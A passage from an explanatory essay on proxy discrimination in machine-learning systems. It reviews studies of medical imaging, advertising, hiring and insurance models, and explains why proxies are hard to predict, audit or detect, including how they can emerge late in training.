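Sharma tested six foundation models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex lowered the accuracy of disease predictions in all 12 combinations of model and disease. On one glaucoma data set, where the healthy people were younger than the patients, erasure lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.09, but the loss was undetectable after matching on age. For an enlarged heart, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex too. Wherever Sharma could match on both, no loss remained above 0.005, the smallest the method can reliably detect.

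This is better evidence of proxy use than any of the work on race, but it concerns age and sex. The glaucoma result also rests on only 79 matched pairs, and the diagnostic models were simple ones that Sharma trained for the test. Another finding is relevant to proxies that grow during training. When Sharma trained a retinal model further on the glaucoma data, its AUC stayed the same but its scores for healthy eyes followed age almost twice as strongly, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

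### A test of blindness at Facebook

A lawsuit over housing advertisements gave researchers a rare chance to compare a commercial system with and without demographic inputs. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to provide a different version for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version, called Special Ad Audiences, does not use several profile fields, including age, gender, school, political and religious views, and zip code.

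Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, gave each list to both the ordinary tool and the blind tool, and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people reached through the ordinary tool and 91.2% of those reached through the blind tool. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%. The blind tool reduced the skew only slightly, and the results for age were similar.

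Facebook does not report the race of people who see an advertisement, so the researchers estimated how far each audience overlapped with two larger lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters. When given a list of Black voters, the blind tool produced an audience that included about 62% of the larger Black list and 12% of the larger white list. The ordinary tool's audience included 61% and 16%, so it was slightly less skewed. But across 20 repetitions with new lists, the blind tool produced slightly less racial skew than the ordinary one. The researchers call the racial results suggestive because they did not know the race of most people in these audiences.

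The gender result shows that the tool could find proxies for gender and that it used them. Without gender as an input, it could reproduce the make-up of the list only through other information associated with gender. The researchers had no access to the algorithm's workings, so they could not say which features it combined. These may have included profession and field of study, which the settlement allowed the tool to consider and which many people would recognise as proxies for gender.

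The experiment also made a proxy unusually useful. The tool looks for people like those on a list, and the main thing the women on the list had in common was their gender, so gender was close to being the target. A more realistic test used a list of Facebook's own employees, as if the company wanted to recruit similar people. With that list, the blind tool's audience for a job advertisement was 88% men, and men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the audience. With a list of random Americans, the figures were 54% and 15%.

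Only part of the skew in who sees an advertisement comes from these tools, because Facebook also decides which members of an audience to show it to. When the researchers targeted two job advertisements at the same audience, 72% of the people who saw the one for a supermarket job were women, and 66% of those who saw the one for a job in artificial intelligence were men. The comparisons between the two tools avoid this problem because they use the same advertisement for both.

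### Dialect in language models

People who write to a language model seldom mention their race, but their dialect may suggest it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked for judgements about the writers. None of the texts mentioned race. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, chose conviction and the death penalty for them more often.

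Because the paired texts differed only in dialect, the experiment shows that dialect changed the answers. This is proxy use because dialect partly indicates race, though many Black Americans do not write this way and some other people do. The mechanism differs from the lender's. Nobody had trained these models on records of past trials or job applications, so the associations presumably came from the vast amount of text in their training data. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

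### Hiring, and what a disparity shows

The best-known example in hiring is a résumé-scoring tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral towards these terms but could not be sure it would not find others. If the report is accurate, the tool had found and was using a proxy with obvious capacity. But Amazon never published the model or data, so no one else can check.

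Much more data is available on pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, based on how they played. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. The games contained no explicit demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

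Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 at which American regulators start to suspect adverse impact. The results were worse when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, they found a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference against Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, they found the same in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the researchers think their figures understate the problem.

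This shows, in a weak sense, that the games contained proxies for race. The score depends only on how an applicant played, so if recommendations differ by race by more than chance, some of the measures the model uses must also differ by race. But they may carry little information about race. Suppose equal numbers of white and Black applicants apply, and a model recommends 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Someone who guessed that everyone recommended was white and everyone else was Black would be right only 57.5% of the time.

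The disparity also does not show why the model uses those measures. In the lender's regression, the weight on a feature combines its own effect, γ, with the part it inherits from A. A game that measures attention might predict good work equally well in every group, while the groups applying for a particular job happen to differ in their scores. Or, if a firm's current employees were mostly white, a model trained to find people like them might favour a style of play only because it was more common among white players. Both models could produce the same ratio. Bommasani and colleagues' study does not distinguish between these explanations, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not test whether the gameplay measures predict race.

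A single cut-off can also turn differences in scores into differences in error rates. If one group's scores tend to be lower, more of its qualified members will fall below the cut-off, even if the model ranks people equally well within each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which includes 117 chest X-ray models, traces the differences it finds to this shared cut-off. Other disparities may reflect who is in the data. Some well-known research found that X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients, but Sutariya and Petersen note in their review that such gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

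A model may also use proxies even when no disparity appears. The overall ratio at pymetrics looked acceptable because it averaged over positions in which groups were treated differently. In a single model, one proxy could lower a group's scores while another raised them by the same amount.

Lawsuits have not yet settled whether models find and use proxies. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for over a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and received only rejections. Another plaintiff alleges that Sirius XM, a radio company, used software that relied on race-correlated data such as schools and zip codes. These are allegations, and neither case has yet produced a public test of the software for proxies.

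### Strong proxies with small effects

Researchers can test what proxies contribute by varying them while holding other things fixed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes such experiments on seven data sets common in fairness research. The researchers changed the training data in controlled ways and measured the effect on unaltered test data, averaging over ten training runs because results vary between runs. Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. In a data set on income, for example, this is the difference between the share of high-earning men and the share of high-earning women whom the model correctly identifies.

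To imitate label bias, they recorded positive cases from the disadvantaged group as negative, for example by marking some women's high incomes as low. They measured proxy strength by the AUC with which the other features predicted the protected attribute. The table gives the results for five of the data sets.

| Data set and protected attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of positives changed | Gap with all positives changed |
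|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

With the original labels, proxy strength does not predict the gap well. Sex can be predicted almost perfectly from the X-rays, yet the gap is only one point. In the reoffending data, the proxies are much weaker but the gap is 17 points. After the researchers corrupt the labels, the gap grows far more where proxies are strong.

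The lender's arithmetic explains why. Changing one group's labels increases the difference that A makes to the recorded outcome, and the proxies determine how much of that difference reaches the predictions. If the features identify the group well, the model can lower its predictions for that group alone. If they identify it poorly, the model tends to lower them for both groups, which reduces accuracy but keeps the gap small. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate did fall as the researchers corrupted the other group's labels.

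The researchers also removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one after another. In the income data, this made the gap grow much more slowly as label bias increased. Removing proxies as well as the attribute therefore helped here, perhaps because the income data have only about a dozen features and so few substitutes for the ones removed.

Underrepresentation mattered less than people often assume. When the researchers removed every woman from the training data on income, the gap rose from 8 to 21 points, but in most of the other data sets, removing the disadvantaged group entirely changed little. When they also corrupted 20% of the group's positive labels, including the group no longer helped in most cases, and in some cases the average gap was smaller without it. Many of these differences were within the variation between runs, but they suggest that collecting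 more records of a group may not help if the new records contain the same errors as the old ones.

Real label bias is probably more complex than a fixed share of changed labels, and the researchers may have treated errors in the original data as correct. Such errors may partly explain the large gap in the crime data before the researchers changed any labels, or the gap may reflect real differences in the features and outcomes.

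American car insurers use scores based on customers' credit histories, and critics argued that these scores stood in for race or income. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2007 that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, so the scores probably raised the average premiums these groups paid. But the scores also predicted claims within each racial group, and they kept most of their predictive value when the agency added race to the model. By the omitted-variable test, little of that value came from standing in for race. Critics objected that insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

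Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum applied similar reasoning to income in 2017. They used individual policyholders' incomes, whereas earlier studies had used neighbourhood averages. They concluded that the scores did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of car insurance claims. This is compatible with a later argument by Prince and Schwarcz, which concerns traits whose predictive value other features cannot replace.

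## Can anyone predict whether a proxy will be found?

Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" in some cases, but they also say that estimating in advance how likely a particular AI system is to discriminate by proxy is "immensely difficult, if not impossible". These claims are compatible, just as an insurer can be fairly sure that some customers' houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

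Someone who wants to predict a proxy may be asking whether a model will find one, which features will form it, or how strong it will be. The answers also depend on how much the person has to go on:

| Stage | Will there be a proxy? | Which features will form it? | How strong will it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the data | Often a safe guess if the data are rich and the target differs between groups | Only familiar ones, such as postcode | Almost impossible to say |
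| With the data, before training | A test can confirm proxy capacity but rarely rule it out | Single features are easy to find, combinations much harder | A test can suggest an upper limit if the data include A |
| After training | A gap in the model's outputs is measurable | Experiments on the model give partial answers | Measurable for people like those in the test |

### Before anyone sees the data

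Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination inevitable only for traits they call directly predictive. Such a trait helps to predict the target in a way that no permitted data can capture more directly. Examples are the gene for Huntington's disease, or sex if a car insurer cannot measure careful driving. If the trait only stands in for something measurable, such as height, that the data happen to omit, they consider proxy discrimination possible but "hardly inevitable". If the trait has no link with the target, they consider proxy discrimination impossible, although the model may still disadvantage a group by coincidence.

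Someone who knows the subject can therefore make a useful forecast without any data. But a model can find a proxy for a trait, even a directly predictive one, only if the features carry information about the trait and the model can extract it. A randomly assigned policy number, for example, carries no information about a customer's genes.

At the extreme, A may be jointly independent of all the features, which means that no combination of their values makes membership of the group more or less likely. No proxy is then possible. A model calculates its output from the features X by some function f, and if X reveals nothing about A, neither does anything calculated from X:

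if Pr(A = 1 | X) = Pr(A = 1), then Pr(A = 1 | f(X)) = Pr(A = 1) for every f

We can rule out a proxy in every possible model only if the inputs X contain no information about the protected attribute A, because otherwise some function of X also contains information about A. Detailed data about people rarely meet this condition.

Davies and Douglas are more cautious than Prince and Schwarcz. They write that if race correlates with recorded reoffending, a machine-learning tool with enough data and no correction for bias will "likely" learn some proxy for race, but only that it "may" learn a perfect one. "Likely" seems the better word for most real systems, since some features carry too little information and some models fail to extract it.

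Weerts and colleagues give another reason to expect a link between predictions and group membership. If the target is associated with A, they argue, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. For yes-or-no predictions, this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the default rates of two groups differ by d, and a model is wrong about a share e₁ of one group and e₀ of the other. Within each group, the predicted default rate can differ from the true rate by no more than the model's error rate there. So

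gap between the groups' predicted rates ≥ d − e₁ − e₀

Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another default. A model that is wrong about 10% of each group must predict default for at least 50% of the first group and at most 30% of the second, a gap of at least 20 points, whichever features it uses.

For the lender whose groups default at 20% and 10%, a model is "sufficiently accurate" only if its error rates for the two groups add up to less than 10 points. Otherwise, the formula does not guarantee a gap in the predictions. A model that predicted no defaults would be wrong about 20% of one group and 10% of the other, and its predictions would show no gap. Many predictions about people are not accurate enough for the guarantee to apply. The formula also does not identify the cause of a gap. If income fully explained the difference in default rates, a model could reproduce that difference by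 using income, which Prince and Schwarcz would not count as proxy discrimination.

### With the data but before training

If the data include A, an analyst can test the features one at a time. Weerts and colleagues do this with the Adult data set, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The strongest candidate for a proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, which scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 45% of the sample listed as husbands or wives, this feature reveals sex almost perfectly. Only one of the 19,716 husbands is recorded as female, and only three of the 2,331 wives as male. The score is low because the other categories, such as "own child", reveal much less.

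Nobody needs statistics to guess that "husband" indicates sex. Combinations are harder to foresee. In the pool of 400 loan applicants, postcode and occupation revealed ethnicity only together. Two fair coins can do the same. Let X₁ and X₂ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let A = 1 when they differ. Each coin is uncorrelated with A, yet together they determine it exactly:

A = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂

The same problem arises with more coins. If A = 1 when three coins show an odd number of heads, even checking every pair of coins will find nothing. In general, checking all combinations of features up to some size cannot rule out a proxy that combines one more feature.

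The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features in each. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion sets of four. If a computer tests a thousand combinations per second, the pairs take about eight minutes, the triples almost two days and the sets of four about 16 months. Weerts and colleagues suggest faster methods such as beam search, which keeps the most promising candidates at each step and extends only those. This can work well when parts of a proxy are informative alone, but neither of the two coins is, so beam search gives an analyst no reason to keep either.

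A large search also turns up false alarms, as Weerts and colleagues warn. If none of the thousand features is related to A, an analyst who flags every pair whose association with A would arise by chance only 5% of the time should expect to flag about 25,000 pairs. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms, but it also removes weak proxies unless the sample is very large. In the Adult data, all 23 people born in Laos belong to one racial category, but Weerts and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from so few people.

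People who know the relevant facts about the world can sometimes predict a proxy without a search. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that started to admit girls in a particular year. Years later, neither attendance at the school nor age may reveal much about a person's sex on its own, but anyone who attended and is old enough must be male. Someone who knows the school's history could predict this proxy immediately. An advertising system may also have location data precise enough to distinguish a women's bathroom from a men's one, but an analyst who has no plan of the building would see nothing unusual in the coordinates.

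All these tests require data on A. Many organisations have no such data or, like pymetrics, have it for only some people. Without it, an analyst can guess which features are suspicious but cannot measure how strong a proxy they form.

### Using a second model as a forecast

An analyst may not need to test every combination to measure proxy capacity. The medical-imaging researchers measured it by training a second model to predict A. Weerts and colleagues recommend this method for complicated proxies, following an earlier test by Feldman and colleagues. If the second model succeeds on people it was not trained on, the analyst doesn't need to know which combination is responsible.

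A failure to predict A is harder to interpret. A linear regression trained on the two coins would do no better than chance, although the coins determine A. Weerts and colleagues therefore advise using the same type of model that the organisation plans to deploy, so that the second model can find the same kinds of relation. This removes one common cause of misleading failures, but others remain. The second model may have fewer examples to learn from, especially if only some people have reported their group. It may also predict A poorly on average but identify a small part of the group very well, as it would with the older graduates of the boys' school.

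If the analyst could find the best possible predictor of A, its success would set a ceiling on the disparity that a decision rule using the same features could produce. To see why, imagine that a lender refuses 60% of the protected group and 20% of everyone else. Someone could use these refusals to guess A, by assuming that everyone refused belongs to the group and everyone accepted does not. The guess would be right for 60% of the group and 80% of the others, an average of 70%. More generally, if b is the highest average anyone could achieve by guessing A from the features, then

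gap between the groups' refusal rates ≤ 2b − 1

The lender in the earlier example has three features that each match A for 80% of people. The best guess of A follows the majority of the three and is right for 89.6% of each group, so the gap in refusal rates between the groups can be at most about 79 points. The actual gap depends on the lender's cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%, the gap reaches that maximum. With a cut-off of 19%, the gap is about 50 points. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender refuses nobody and there is no gap. The model is the same in all three cases, so even someone who predicted the model perfectly could not tell how large the gap would be until the lender chose a cut-off.

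In practice, the analyst has only the best predictor found so far, and a better one may exist, so a failed test does not show that the ceiling is low.

A successful test doesn't show that the deployed model will use the proxy either. Weerts and colleagues say a model might ignore an available proxy because it doesn't help to predict the target, or because the training procedure penalises complexity and so favours a small number of more informative features. Either reason may explain why the chest X-rays described earlier revealed sex so well but led to almost no gap between the sexes.

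### Why the same data can produce different proxies

Some forecasts would remain uncertain even if the analyst knew everything about the data and the training method. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on data like the training data. Which one it returns may depend on the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's starting weights.

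D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million internal numbers, on the same text with different seeds. They then trained each copy 20 more times on each of two tasks, again changing only the seed. In the first task, the models scored how similar two sentences were, and the correlation with human scores was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all 100 models. In the second, the models decided whom a pronoun referred to, and accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%.

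The researchers then measured how strongly the models associated occupations with gender. For example, they checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They correlated such differences with the share of women in each occupation in American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on the similarity task and from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 on the pronoun task among models of different types, so changing the seed alone produced about as much variation as changing the type of model.

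More accurate models did not reliably have stronger gender associations. The rank correlation between the two was 0.21 on the similarity task and 0.08 on the pronoun task, and neither was clearly different from zero. A model's accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting how much it relied on gender.

These tests measure how strongly a model links occupation to gender, which matters if the model is later used to judge people and is given their occupation but not their gender. The tests include gender explicitly, so they do not directly measure a proxy for a missing attribute. BERT is also an old model. D'Amour and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same problem in ten models that diagnosed skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between models for some skin types than overall. For one skin type, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain, but the researchers describe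 this result as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases in which a model must use an undesirable feature to predict the training data as well as possible. For instance, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information that the photographs lacked. Retraining the model with a new random seed would probably not remove its reliance on the ink.

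This contrast explains much of the disagreement about whether proxies are predictable. If a proxy carries useful information that no other feature has, all the best models will use it, and Prince and Schwarcz's claim of inevitability is roughly right. If several features carry the same information, equally good models can use different ones. Suppose the lender records the same proxy twice, as P and Q. A regression could give P a weight of 6 points and Q zero, the reverse, or 3 points each. The predictions would be identical, so the repayment records cannot determine which weights are correct.

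Researchers call the existence of such alternatives model multiplicity, and they call the set of nearly best models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If L(h) is the error of model h on the data and h* is the best model of a given type, the set contains every model of that type for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes several ways in which such models can differ. They may make different predictions for the same person, support different explanations of one prediction, or satisfy fairness criteria to different degrees. The lender's regressions differ only in their explanations.

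Different explanations can lead to similar predictions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring models of similar accuracy from the same kinds of records. The models gave many features very different weights, yet on average two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

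If many models are each wrong about 30% of people, and the errors are spread as evenly as possible, two models picked at random will disagree about roughly 42% of people. The RisCanvi models disagreed about only 9% because they tended to make the same mistakes. In a case like this, it may be easier to predict whom a model will classify as high risk than which features it will use. An ethnic disparity might come mainly from address in one model and from employment in another, while most people get the same result from both.

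The RisCanvi result may not apply widely, however. Singh and Castillo kept only models with relatively small differences in error rates between groups, and they allowed no risk factor to lower the score. Both restrictions may have made the models more alike. Singh and Castillo also note that earlier studies of other data sets often found much more disagreement. Because they selected for small differences in error rates between groups, their models cannot show how much those differences would otherwise vary.

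In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show mathematically that, in most reasonable settings, a given decision rule has an alternative with a smaller gap between groups' selection rates. They also generated alternative models at random, tested them on new data, and in some cases found a smaller gap with no loss of usefulness to the firm. Knowing the data and the required accuracy is therefore often not enough to predict how large a disparity will be.

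### How hard is it to check a finished model?

Once a model exists, an investigator can examine it instead of predicting what it will be like, but some complete checks are computationally hard. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) shows that testing one version of fairness through unawareness is coNP-complete when some combinations of protected and unprotected features cannot occur. This makes the test as hard as proving that no combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

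The paper also considers a criterion called universal fairness, which is coNP-complete to test if no constraints connect protected and unprotected features. If such constraints exist, the paper gives a higher upper bound on the difficulty, so testing may be harder. Proxies depend on links between protected and unprotected features, so the cases of most interest here may also be the hardest to verify.

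*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) concerns fairness towards many groups at once, such as every group defined by a combination of race, sex and age. It proves that checking a model for unfairness to any of these groups is equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding the rule of a certain type that best fits some data, even if no rule fits perfectly. Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as "X and Y and not Z". Although the result is about finding disadvantaged groups, it also matters for finding proxies, because training a second model to predict A is also a search for the best-fitting rule. No fast method is therefore guaranteed to find the best rule in every case.

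*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs when they can only send cases to a model and observe its answers. Even approximating the smallest sufficient number is intractable in general, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time. The paper gives a faster method that needs nearly as few queries as the best possible one.

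These worst-case results do not rule out useful ordinary checks. People routinely train useful classifiers even though agnostic learning is hard in the worst case. Laufer and colleagues prove that it is hard in general to find an equally useful model with less disparity, but they argue that this is a weak barrier because efficient methods can come close to the best answer.

Checking a model's overall disparity is much easier than any of these tasks if the investigator can draw random people from each group and accept a tiny risk of error. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) does this with a tool called VeriFair. The paper tests it on 39 small problems, with the probability of a wrong answer set at no more than one in ten billion. The models had at most six inputs, so these tests alone provide little evidence about large systems. But the survey *Trustworthy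 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the approach as scalable because it treats the model as a black box.

The arithmetic supports this. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the number of random people needed to estimate a group's refusal rate to within t, with a probability of error no greater than δ, is at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

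An estimate within one percentage point, with a one-in-ten-billion risk of a larger error, requires a sample of about 119,000. The formula does not depend on the number of features, so the same sample size is enough for a model with ten inputs or ten thousand. The practical difficulty is finding a sample, or a statistical model of the population, that accurately represents the people the system will judge.

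Sampling can show that a model refuses one group more often without identifying the features responsible. It can also mislead if someone has adjusted the model to the data used for the check. Laufer and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd lending rule that accepts exactly those people who repaid in an old data set and everyone in a newer one. If no two applicants are identical, the rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for future applicants. The researchers conclude that comparing models requires projecting how each would perform on people outside the data, which takes judgement as well as measurement.

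### In what sense is it impossible?

If an engineer fixes the data, the program, the random seed and the hardware's behaviour, the training calculation will usually produce the same model again. But for a large model, nobody knows a general way to predict which proxies it will use without doing most of the training, so the engineer normally has to train the model and examine it.

Engineers can still make a statistical forecast by training several trial models. Suppose they train 20 models with different seeds and measure how much each relies on a suspected proxy. If the next model comes from the same process, its reliance has a 19 in 21 chance, or about 90%, of falling between the lowest and highest of the 20. This works without any theory of why the models differ. But the engineers have to know which proxy to measure, and training a large model 20 times may be too expensive.

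The trial models must also differ from one another in every way the real model could vary. In D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun task, models that started from the same copy of BERT tended to have similar gender associations, so 20 models built on one copy would give a poor idea of how much those associations vary across copies. The trial models must stop training at the same point as the real model, because a model's use of a proxy can change during training.

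Prince and Schwarcz are pessimistic for a somewhat different reason. Their definition depends on why a feature is useful, so a forecast has to explain why the attribute predicts the target. They describe a chain in which age stands in for years since graduation, which stands in for comfort with new technology, which predicts job performance. A feature that reveals age might be useful because of any link in this chain, or several at once. More records of age and performance would not separate these links. An employer would also need data on the later ones, such as a test of how quickly applicants learn new software.

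## Why might a proxy appear late in training?

A model learns some patterns more slowly than others, so it may start to use a proxy only late in training. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this of some proxies. But in most experiments models have picked up misleading patterns early, and apparently nobody has published a case in which a proxy for a protected attribute was absent early in training and appeared later.

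### Slow weights

Suppose a lender fits a linear regression by gradient descent, starting every weight at zero and repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to reduce squared error. The model uses two uncorrelated features. The first is income, rescaled to have a variance of 1. The second is 1 if the applicant has an account with a small money-transfer firm whose customers mostly belong to one immigrant group, and 0 otherwise. Only one applicant in a hundred has an account, so the second feature has a variance of about 0.01.

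Each step closes a fixed fraction of the distance between a weight w_i and its final value w_i*. That fraction is the step size multiplied by the feature's variance, λ_i. After many small steps the weight is

w_i(t) = w_i* · (1 − exp(−λ_i t))

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the two weights grow like this:

| t | Steps | Income (λ = 1), share of final weight | Account (λ = 0.01), share of final weight |
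|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 5 | 500 | 99% | 5% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 100% | 39% |
| 460 | 46,000 | 100% | 99% |

If account holders default 10 percentage points more often than other applicants with the same income, the model adds only half a point to their predicted risk at t = 5. An auditor who checked it then would probably conclude that it doesn't use the account. By t = 460, it adds 9.9 points.

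The lender would see little sign of the proxy in its own measure of progress. If about 15% of applicants default, learning the whole penalty reduces squared error by roughly 0.1%, because so few people have an account. Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out cases stops falling, so this lender might stop before the account mattered much. The proxy would then appear when someone ran the same program on the same data for longer.

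The lender could rescale both features to the same variance, as many engineers do, and the model would then learn the money-transfer account as quickly as the other feature. Rescaling helps less with combinations of features. Suppose the data contain years since leaving education and years of paid work, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Gradient descent behaves as if it had two features, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, with variances of 1.99 and 0.01. The sum roughly reflects age, and the model learns it almost at once. The difference roughly reflects time spent out of paid work. It partly reveals sex, because women more often take breaks to raise children, and the model learns it as slowly as it learned the money-transfer account before rescaling.

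A similar formula holds for very wide neural networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) divides such a network's error into independent patterns across the training cases. Under squared error, the error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλ_i t), where η is the step size, t is the number of training steps, no longer multiplied by η, and λ_i measures how readily the network's output changes along that pattern. In networks of ordinary width, the λ_i can change during training, so the formula is only a guide.

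### Boosting, layers and late rules

Boosting, a popular method for tables of financial data, builds a model from many small decision trees. Each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier trees, and the model adds only a fraction of that prediction, such as a tenth.

Imagine that people with low incomes default 20 points more often than people with high incomes, and people with some feature P default 2 points more often than people without it. Half the applicants have a low income and half have P, independently. Each tree makes a single split, on whichever feature has the larger remaining gap. Every split on income shrinks the income gap by a tenth, so after 22 trees it is down to 1.97 points, and the 23rd tree is the first to split on P. Someone who opened the model after 20 trees would find no mention of P at all. (In real data, chance variation would blur the exact number.)

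Neural networks have a further source of delay. A feature influences the output through several layers, so its effect is a product of weights. In the simplest case the effect is u = ab, where a and b start out equal and close to zero, and neither can grow quickly while the other is tiny. For a feature with a variance of 1 and a final effect of s, gradient descent gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) · exp(−2st))

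where u₀ is the starting effect. If u₀ is 0.001, a pattern with s = 1 reaches 96% of its final effect by t = 5. A pattern with s = 0.1 has reached only 3% by then and gets halfway at about t = 23. In the linear regression, two features with the same variance would have been equally fast, whatever their final weights. Here the weaker one comes later, and many emergent proxies are weak.

Networks also tend to learn complicated patterns later than simple ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks first made much the same predictions as the best linear model and only later began to use more complex features. A network that learns in this order would use income before it picked out the northern drivers and southern cooks in the pool of 400 applicants.

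Large networks can also memorise individual cases, usually after fitting the common patterns. A case that occurs once in ten thousand makes up little of the average error until the network has fitted nearly all the others. Suppose a clerk wrongly recorded defaults for a few borrowers who attended the school in the earlier example when it admitted only boys. Late in training, the network may fit those records and raise its estimate of default risk for new applicants of the same age who attended that school, all of whom are men.

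The most dramatic delay is called grokking. A network fits its training cases almost perfectly, does badly on new cases for a long time, and then quite suddenly does well on them. Researchers at OpenAI described this in 2022 in small networks that learned to complete tables of modular arithmetic. One network took more than a hundred times as long to get new entries right as to fit the ones it had seen. A common explanation is that the network memorises first and later finds a general rule that needs smaller weights, which many training methods favour.

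If the general rule were that northern drivers and southern cooks default more, the network's predictions for new applicants would start to follow ethnicity only once it learned the rule. This is speculative, because researchers have seen grokking most clearly in small problems with an exact answer, and loan records don't have one.

### Why misleading patterns usually come early

Most research on when proxies appear in training concerns spurious features, which predict the target in the training data but not for the reason the designers want. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A model can classify most of these birds correctly using only the background.

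Lim and colleagues explain why a network learns the background first. When a feature divides most training cases into large clusters, the patterns that separate those clusters tend to have a large λ, so the error along them disappears quickly. Lim and colleagues also found that, in a small image network, the fastest patterns responded to the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network was supposed to detect blonde hair, but the fastest patterns responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair. Most blonde people in CelebA are women, so gender is one of the spurious features there.

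Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for a simplified wide network. Let α be the share of training cases in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and genuine features. If

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

then there is a period at the start of training in which the network's average output leans towards the right answer for cases that fit the spurious pattern and towards the wrong answer for cases that don't. During this period it does worse on the exceptions than a coin would. With 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine one for this to happen. With 60% agreement it has to be five times as strong. The theorem does not give the length of the period, and it is silent about spurious features too weak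 to meet the condition.

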